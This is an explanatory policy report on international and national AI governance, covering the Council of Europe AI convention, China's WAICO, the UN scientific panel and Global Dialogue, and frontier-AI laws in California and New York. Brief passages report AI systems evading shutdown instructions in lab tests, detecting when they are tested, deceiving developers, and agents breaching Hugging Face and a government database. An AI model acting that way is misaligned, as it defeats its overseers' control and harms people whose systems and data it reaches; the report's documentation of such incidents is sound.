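The AI Act and its standards apply only to what companies sell or use in Europe, but a treaty can bind governments on several continents. Since 2024, states have signed two treaties that deal specifically with AI. The Council of Europe's convention would require its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI. The other would create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body in Shanghai that China proposed, mainly to give its members better access to AI. In early December 2026, the convention was not in force, and governments were still ratifying WAICO's founding agreement.

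### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, though its members include all 27 EU countries as well as Britain, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its members negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024), and countries could sign it from 5 September.

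The English text, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. These say little about what a government actually has to do. Other chapters are more specific:

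- If an AI system that could significantly affect human rights makes or heavily influences a decision, the people affected must get enough information to contest it. They must also have somewhere to complain.
- Where the context calls for it, people should learn that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human.
- Governments must make sure that someone assesses and reduces the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
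- Each government must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it thinks are incompatible with human rights.
- Each government must have at least one independent body that oversees compliance.

Suppose a welfare office uses software to decide who receives a benefit. Under the convention, the office would have to document the software and its use. Anyone who lost the benefit would be entitled to enough information to argue that the software had made a mistake, and could file a complaint with an authority. The convention doesn't say how often the software may be wrong, or whether a person must make the final decision.

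Each party agrees to "adopt or maintain" suitable domestic measures, so a country whose laws already meet the convention's terms doesn't need new laws.

The convention also leaves out some of the most sensitive uses of AI. A party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all, so it places no limits on autonomous weapons. The text doesn't define national security, so a government could try to use the exception for a surveillance system that critics regard as ordinary policing.

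Research and development are exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because this exception depends on what a test might do to people, it would probably fit an AI agent that escapes from a test and steals personal data better than the AI Act's narrower exception for real-world trials would.

### How far it covers private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks those companies create. It has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration later.

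This choice was a compromise. The United States wanted the convention to cover public bodies, with each country free to extend it to companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover companies too, as the AI Act does. Both sides had reason to settle, since the United States is home to most of the leading developers and a convention without it would have looked like a European project. Under the final text, a party cannot ignore private companies, but it has wide discretion over what to do about them.

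Three signatories have declared how they will handle private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's principles and duties to those companies. The EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures, which it did not specify.

If a bank used AI to reject loan applications, its customers in Norway would therefore have the convention's protections, including enough information to contest the decision. Its customers in Ukraine would have whatever protection their government considered appropriate. It would be hard to show that Ukraine had broken its promise, because the convention doesn't set a minimum for that protection. A government might argue that its companies' voluntary commitments were enough.

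Campaign groups objected to this flexibility, and to the national security exception, before the negotiations ended. The EU's data protection supervisor warned in March 2024 that countries would apply the draft differently because it was so general. The first three declarations support that criticism, since they differ even though all come from Europe.

### Why it is not yet in force

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch register listed 21 signatories. Fifteen were members of the Council of Europe, and the others were the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified.

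The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. In October the convention therefore still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

The EU has made the second condition harder to meet by deciding that only the Union should join. This is because the convention overlaps so much with EU law that EU countries no longer have the power to join on their own. The three ratifications must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had not signed by October, which leaves 15 signatories.

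The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last necessary ratification. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October 2026, the day after the Dutch register's count, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Some websites wrongly reported that it was already in force in 2025.

The United States looks unlikely to ratify the convention for now. The Biden administration signed it, but a treaty of this kind would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Trump administration says it rejects global governance of AI. Signing without ratifying places little burden on the United States, which has not yet had to say how it would treat companies under the convention.

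### What the EU's ratification adds

The European Parliament approved the convention in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. EU governments approved it in April. The EU ratified it on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) says that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, including laws on data protection, discrimination, political advertising and defective products. The convention adds no new duties for a company that already complies with these laws, and no new rights for a rejected job applicant in France.

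The convention could still make it harder for the EU to weaken its own rules. Once it is in force, EU lawmakers can amend the AI Act, but to remove protections the convention requires without breaching it, they would have to keep equivalent ones elsewhere or withdraw from the convention, which takes about three months' notice. This safeguard is modest because the convention's terms are so broad that many amendments would comply with them.

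The timing of the AI Act shows how modest the convention is. Two months after ratifying the convention, the EU postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI until December 2027. If enough other states ratify soon, the convention will bind the EU before those rules apply. The EU could point to its data protection and anti-discrimination laws in the meantime, but it chose the AI Act as its main way of meeting its obligations under the convention.

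The EU also gains a say in the Conference of the Parties, which will recommend how parties should interpret and apply the convention and will consider amendments. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its member states. If all 20 other signatories ratified and had one vote each, the EU would hold a majority, with 27 of the 47 votes.

Other governments have an obvious reason to resist giving the EU 27 votes, and they can do so when the parties set the Conference's rules of procedure. The parties must agree on those rules by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. The Council of the European Union says that if the EU doesn't get its 27 votes, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the Union.

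Under the same decision, the Commission is to avoid discussing or taking positions on national security at the Conference, since the EU leaves that subject to its member states. The EU, the convention's largest party, would therefore take no part even in a debate about how far the national security exception should reach.

Elsewhere in Europe the convention may change less than the number of signatories suggests. Of the 15 non-EU members that have signed, seven are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt EU law to join. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway already follow most of the EU's single-market rules. The convention could matter more in Switzerland and Britain, which do not have to adopt the AI Act, and in countries outside Europe that have no general law on AI.

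The European Parliament argues that the Council of Europe convention helps protect children, who are especially vulnerable to manipulative chatbots. The convention requires parties to take account of children's needs, but most of the detailed protection for children in the EU comes from EU law. A better argument for the convention is that its broad terms let governments with very different legal systems accept the same minimum standards. A treaty as detailed as the AI Act would probably not have attracted Japan, Uruguay and the United States.

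### A new organisation in Shanghai

The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

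The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Many guests at that year's conference did not sign. The conference opened the day after the ceremony and drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

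Eight more countries signed at the end of July. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

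Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) announced the organisation's creation the day after the first 29 countries signed the agreement. This was premature, because governments still had to approve it. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, making China the first founding member to do so. Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's prime minister had since signed a decree accepting the agreement. Russia is to notify the Chinese government of its acceptance, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

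### What WAICO is meant to do

The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and takes a "people-centered approach", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its functions include bringing technical standards closer together, making members' systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). RCC is an association of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, six of which were among the first 29 signatories.

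*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a Xinhua report by Sun and Zhou (2026), describes three priorities for the World AI Cooperation Organization. The first is to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it. The third is to support the United Nations and work towards a "fair and reasonable" system of global governance. None of these priorities limits how members develop AI.

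Sun and Zhou report that joining the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will not bring "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. This assurance makes WAICO easy to join, but a government could treat almost any limit as unnecessary, so the organisation seems unlikely to restrict what its members build.

Much less is clear about how WAICO will work. The agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision-making and membership, but Xinhua and China Daily do not report who will pay for WAICO, how its members will vote or how many must ratify the agreement before it can begin. If China provides most of the money, it could strongly influence the programme even with only one vote. A consensus rule, under which any member can block a decision, would protect small countries from being outvoted but would also let China or Russia stop a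 proposal for strict safety rules.

### Why developing countries might join

Most countries took no part in the AI initiatives that the UN advisory body examined in 2024. The World AI Cooperation Organization offers membership, training and technology to governments that cannot join the G7.

Kazakhstan is an example of what a member may hope to gain from WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says countries now compete for talent, computing power and data, and for the chance to shape international rules. According to *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026), the country wants to help set standards, cooperate more closely on technology and attract more investment. It has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia. It is also planning data centres with a capacity of up to one gigawatt, which will need chips and customers.

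In June 2026 Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply of chips, AI and rare earths, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Joining both makes sense because Kazakhstan may need American chips as well as Chinese models, and neither initiative has required it to choose.

China has its own reasons to offer this help. Matching buyers with suppliers would bring Chinese companies new customers. Shared standards could help them too, because a country that builds its public services around Chinese technology may find it expensive to switch. Members could also coordinate their votes in the international standards committees, where each country has one vote. The training could still be useful to the people who receive it, but a poor country would be wise to ask what maintaining a system will cost after the free help ends.

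President Xi Jinping has called WAICO an answer to the needs of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and described the organisation as a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023, Xinhua reports. He also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". That is the best argument for WAICO, but also for forums that include Western countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, believes WAICO could become a leading international institution.

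Some participants at a Brookings discussion on 23 July called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also noted that it had no Western members and few from Africa. Whether African membership was low depends on the comparison, since ten African countries made up about a third of the first 29 signatories but fewer than a fifth of all African states. Three more signed a week after the discussion.

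Participants also suggested that China had helped other countries more by publishing its models than through diplomatic promises. A university in Tanzania can already download a Chinese model without a treaty, so WAICO will have to offer something else, such as computing power, or engineers who can adapt the model to Swahili. It has not announced a budget or targets for either.

### Why major Western democracies stayed out

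The United States has the simplest reason, since the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI even in forums its allies lead. It also wants other countries to buy American AI, and WAICO would help China compete for those customers.

European governments support international rules, so they probably have other reasons for staying out of WAICO. A Chinese-led organisation based in Shanghai would increase Beijing's influence over standards. Russia is a founding member, and most European governments have tried to isolate it since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. WAICO's stated aims also emphasise development and national sovereignty more than the individual rights that the Council of Europe's convention is meant to protect. Rich countries need less help with training and access to AI, so they would gain little from supporting a rival's project.

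Western governments that stay out of WAICO will have less influence over the rules of an organisation that many developing countries want to use, and their absence may tie WAICO more closely to China. Some participants at the Brookings discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together make AI governance look like a choice between two camps.

Membership does not divide democracies from other states, however. Brazil and Indonesia, which both choose their governments in competitive elections, signed the Shanghai agreement. Georgia signed both that agreement and the Council of Europe's convention.

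### Duties without members, members without duties

The main trade-off between the two treaties is between what they ask of governments and how many governments they attract.

| | Council of Europe convention | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Share technology and cooperate on AI governance |
| Signatories | 21, including the EU | 38 |
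| Approved by | The EU (as of 23 October 2026) | China and Russia (as of 18 November 2026) |
| Duties on members | Provide remedies, manage risks and set up oversight | No limits on AI development announced |
| Private companies | Each party chooses how to deal with them | No rules announced |
| Checks on members | Reports to the Conference of the Parties | None announced |

The convention has the stronger text but weak enforcement. Within two years of joining, and regularly after that, each party must report what it has done to apply the convention. The Conference of the Parties can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a government or order it to change its law. If two parties disagree, they must settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means.

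Individuals cannot complain to the Conference either. Someone in a Council of Europe country may be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, but that court rules on an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI convention depends mostly on national courts and regulators, so it would do the most good in countries where these are already independent.

WAICO has more signatories, but its members have given up almost nothing to join. It could still help limit harm if its training covered work that countries without specialists cannot do, such as testing a hiring system for discrimination or investigating a cyberattack by an AI agent. A course on how to install Chinese software, by contrast, would increase the use of AI without making it safer.

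Neither treaty sets limits on frontier models. The convention's duty to manage risks could cover a powerful model that threatened people's rights, but the convention does not define when a model is too dangerous to build or release. The two countries with the leading developers have also signed different treaties. China belongs to WAICO, while the United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

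The convention will be hard to extend to WAICO's members. Only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the countries that helped to negotiate the text can sign it now. Other countries can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite them. That rule applies to China, and also to Brazil and Indonesia, even if they want stronger obligations than WAICO offers.

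## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 independent experts on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all 193 member states. Those members include China, which has not joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the United States, which has not joined the World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, and by early December 2026 the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, was asking governments for something stronger. By then the panel had published a preliminary report and the Dialogue had met once.

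### What the General Assembly created

Governments had agreed in September 2024 to set up both bodies, as part of a wider agreement on technology called the Global Digital Compact. They settled the details in resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It publishes a summary report each year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Dialogue lasts up to two days and takes place alongside another UN meeting, alternately in Geneva and New York. Governments discuss AI there with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The subjects include safety, human rights and poorer countries' access to computing power.

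Neither body has power over a government or a company. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. The resolution does not authorize it to demand documents from a developer or test a model. The Dialogue produces only a non-binding summary, written by its two co-chairs.

The panel and the Dialogue must also keep to non-military matters. This limit is hard to apply to technologies that both armies and criminals can use. The panel decided that it could study how private groups might use AI to make biological weapons, but that the military side of the subject was outside its mandate.

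The resolution asks the UN to support both bodies from existing resources and invites donations, including from companies, provided the donations are made public. The UN's finances are shaky because some members pay their contributions late or not in full. The panel may therefore come to depend on donors, some of which could have an interest in its findings.

### Choosing the 40 experts

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. Guterres then recommended 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint.

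The resolution allows at most two members from any one country or employer. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and 34 other countries have one. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. UN employees cannot join, but people who work for AI companies can if they disclose their conflicts of interest. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

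On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 members of the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that the Assembly had held a vote.

The United States "strongly" objected to the panel, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), though it had not forced a vote on the resolution that created the panel. In 2024, the Biden administration had led a General Assembly resolution on AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that even the first Trump administration endorsed international AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on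 AI, and that the second seems to have departed from this approach.

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States could not stop the UN from studying AI. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the panel, although their government voted against it.

### What the panel found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said the panel's members, most of whom had never worked together before, wrote it in about a month and a half. The first full report is due in 2027.

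The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance

The panel concludes that AI's abilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel warns that some models can tell when they are being tested. There is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and in laboratory settings AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

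The panel also doubts the popular remedy of having a person check the AI's work. Adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. People are more useful on tasks that involve high uncertainty or ethical judgment, or that software cannot yet check. The panel finds that nobody has turned "human oversight" into a requirement that a regulator could measure. The EU committees still writing a standard on human oversight face the same problem.

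The findings also show that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to local needs.

Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, so the countries least able to test a model may also get its weakest safeguards. Machine translation has made serious medical errors in Tigrinya, a language of northern Ethiopia and Eritrea with at least 7 million speakers. It has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

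The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to company codes of ethics. Their effects are rarely measured, and the panel says there is little evidence that they work. It plans a separate brief on this question.

### Where the evidence runs out

The panel acknowledges that forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of ten and that evidence on jobs is mixed. In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel reports that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop a biological weapon, but says the size of the risk is poorly understood.

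Such gaps create what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to regulate well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The panel can't resolve this dilemma for them, because deciding how much proof to wait for is a political choice.

At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

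The report does not always keep to this rule. It says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, which is effectively a recommendation. It also calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The UN set up the panel and would gain a larger role from such a platform, so this suggestion makes it easier for critics of the UN to question the panel's neutrality.

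### Why governments don't edit the report

The UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), also avoids recommending policies, but it gives governments much more control over the text. Scientists draft a summary of each major report. Government delegates then go through it line by line and approve a sentence only if no government still objects. The scientists can refuse changes that contradict the research in the full report.

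The AI panel presents its report to the Dialogue, and the panel's co-chairs hear the General Assembly's views up to twice a year, but Resolution 79/325 does not require governments to approve the report's wording. A country with a large AI industry therefore had no formal chance to soften the finding that companies largely design their own safety tests.

This also makes the panel faster than the IPCC, which takes several years to complete a full assessment. In September, the AI panel published its brief on OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, about two months after it happened.

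The disadvantage is that governments have less reason to stand by the findings. A government that has approved an IPCC summary can't easily dismiss it later. By contrast, the United States voted against the AI panel's members and has not endorsed any of their report. The panel's speed probably outweighs this disadvantage, because AI changes too quickly for a text that takes years to negotiate.

The panel's scientists face pressure to compromise even without governments involved. Ressa described the report as the minimum that all 40 scientists accept, and called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because they had to agree and the most contested findings needed the most negotiation. The report itself claims only a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. Readers who want to know how bad the risks could be will also need other sources.

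### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, though some accounts say that all 193 UN members took part. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The two aims overlap, since a country needs skilled people to test a model. But they compete for money and attention, and most governments at the UN worry about their countries missing out on AI as well as being harmed by it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026)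 describes the gap separating the United States and China from all other countries as a central concern of the meeting.

Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities in Geneva, according to IISD. The EU called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

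The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
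- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

Governments are unlikely to object to any of these, and none of them limits what a developer may build. Civil society groups wanted the summary to include bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and manipulative AI design, among others, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They also wanted a ban on AI that uses lethal force, although the resolution keeps military AI off the Dialogue's agenda. The four areas of convergence include none of these bans.

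The main disagreements in Geneva were therefore about what to do first and whether to prohibit anything. Both reflected a dispute over whether the UN should have a role in setting rules, and that dispute became more open in the autumn.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

World leaders gathered in New York in late September for the General Assembly's annual debate. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. Days before the debate, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

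On 23 September France, which held the Security Council presidency, called ministers together to discuss frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. On the same day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

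France tried to bring AI within the Security Council's remit of international peace and security by arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry more widely available. If the Council accepts this argument, that could matter far more than anything the Global Dialogue agrees on, because the Council's decisions can be binding.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. The meeting was only a briefing, and the United States could veto any binding decision that followed.

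Kratsios objected to what the talks might lead to, not to the talks themselves, and his government had sent someone to Geneva. His objection will be a problem for the second Dialogue, whose co-chairs have to hold consultations so that governments can agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance.

### A one-year deadline from Bridgetown

In November Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At its close on 23 November, Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said countries needed independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

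Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, calls on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

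These requests show that small states can pursue both safety and access. A country such as Barbados will not build a frontier model, but an AI agent can break into its hospitals' computers as easily as any other country's. Shared chips would help its engineers build useful systems and test foreign ones.

Guterres's deadline looks very ambitious given the UN's record. Almost 22 months passed between the decision to create the Dialogue and its first meeting, even though it was only a forum for discussion. A framework with independent oversight would require more from governments. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the request.

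The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Any common understandings will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Participants in a discussion at Brookings noted that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more.

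### Is it worth including everyone?

Supporters of the UN process say its strength is legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains their reasoning that the UN is the only platform through which every country can help shape global rules. Some participants at Brookings saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance.

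Critics object that a text everyone can accept will have little substance. Before the Geneva meeting, Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn’t Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* warned against another forum that produces "de minimis consensus language" and leaves each country to interpret it alone. It called for a short list of tasks, named people to lead them and a regular reporting cycle. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) is more sympathetic to the UN but also notes that the inclusiveness that makes the process legitimate makes agreement harder.

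So far, the four areas of convergence from Geneva support the critics, but it is less clear that including everyone is the cause. The General Assembly can decide by majority, as it did when it appointed the panel over American opposition. A majority could also call for strict limits on frontier models, but its resolution would be a recommendation, which the country with the most frontier developers could ignore. The main obstacle to UN limits on frontier AI is therefore opposition from one or two powerful members, which a smaller forum would also face. Participants at Brookings doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving models with published weights.

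The UN's universal membership is more useful for work that does not need a superpower's consent. An incident register is more informative when more countries report to it, and a poor country can use the panel's findings without paying for its own assessment. One participant at Brookings compared the UN's most plausible role, coordinating existing institutions, to that of an orchestra conductor.

Child protection may be the best test of whether the Dialogue can go further. It was one of the co-chairs' recurring themes, Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva, and the G7's leaders had called in June for AI systems suited to a user's age. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. If governments can't agree on common measures against such deepfakes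 by May 2027, they are unlikely to agree on limits for frontier models by November.

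## National regulators in the United States, China and South Korea

A country can give orders to any AI company that does business there, a power the UN lacks. The United States, China and South Korea use this power differently. The US federal government has no general law on AI, so California and New York have written their own laws for frontier developers. China requires companies to register a chatbot before they offer it to the public, but checks it mainly for forbidden content. South Korea has one law for the whole field, but its fines are negligible for a large company.

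| | Who regulates developers | What a developer must do before release | Can officials stop a release? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Existing agencies, each in its own field | Nothing specific to frontier models | Not under an AI law, though export controls can have that effect | Depends on the law the agency applies |
| California | The attorney general | Publish a report on the model | No | $1 million per violation |
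| New York, from January 2027 | The financial regulator and the attorney general | Much the same as in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration | Pass a security assessment and register, if the service is public | Yes | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law |
| South Korea | The science ministry | Assess and reduce risks, for the largest models | Only by ordering a company to stop breaking the law | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

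### Old federal agencies, new state laws

American agencies apply older laws to AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain it, for example, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives customers about what its AI does. This works reasonably well for products in a field that an agency already knows, but a model that can both summarise X-rays and write malware doesn't fit within any one agency's field.

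President Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, left this gap open. It states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. In August officials would not disclose who had seen the secret framework for the voluntary tests, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). An ethics watchdog has since sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", Law360 reports in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

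California was the first state to pass a law on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York later adopted the same computing threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

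California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a capable model is more likely to fall below it. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold, but California's officials can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* and the bill's text from the California Legislature describe four main duties for a large developer:

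1. It publishes a safety framework and reviews it every year. The framework has to cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's response to incidents, among other things.
2. Before releasing a new or modified frontier model, it publishes a report on the model's abilities and intended uses, including the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk.
3. It reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.
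4. It sends the same office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. The fourth duty is unusual because it covers models that a company has not released, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

Before passing the bill, lawmakers lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the final law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the breach would probably not have qualified as a loss of control. It might have qualified under another category, which covers models that deceive their own developers.

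The legislature's original bill for New York's RAISE Act was stricter than the final law and would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

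The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law closely and drops the ban. It also cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

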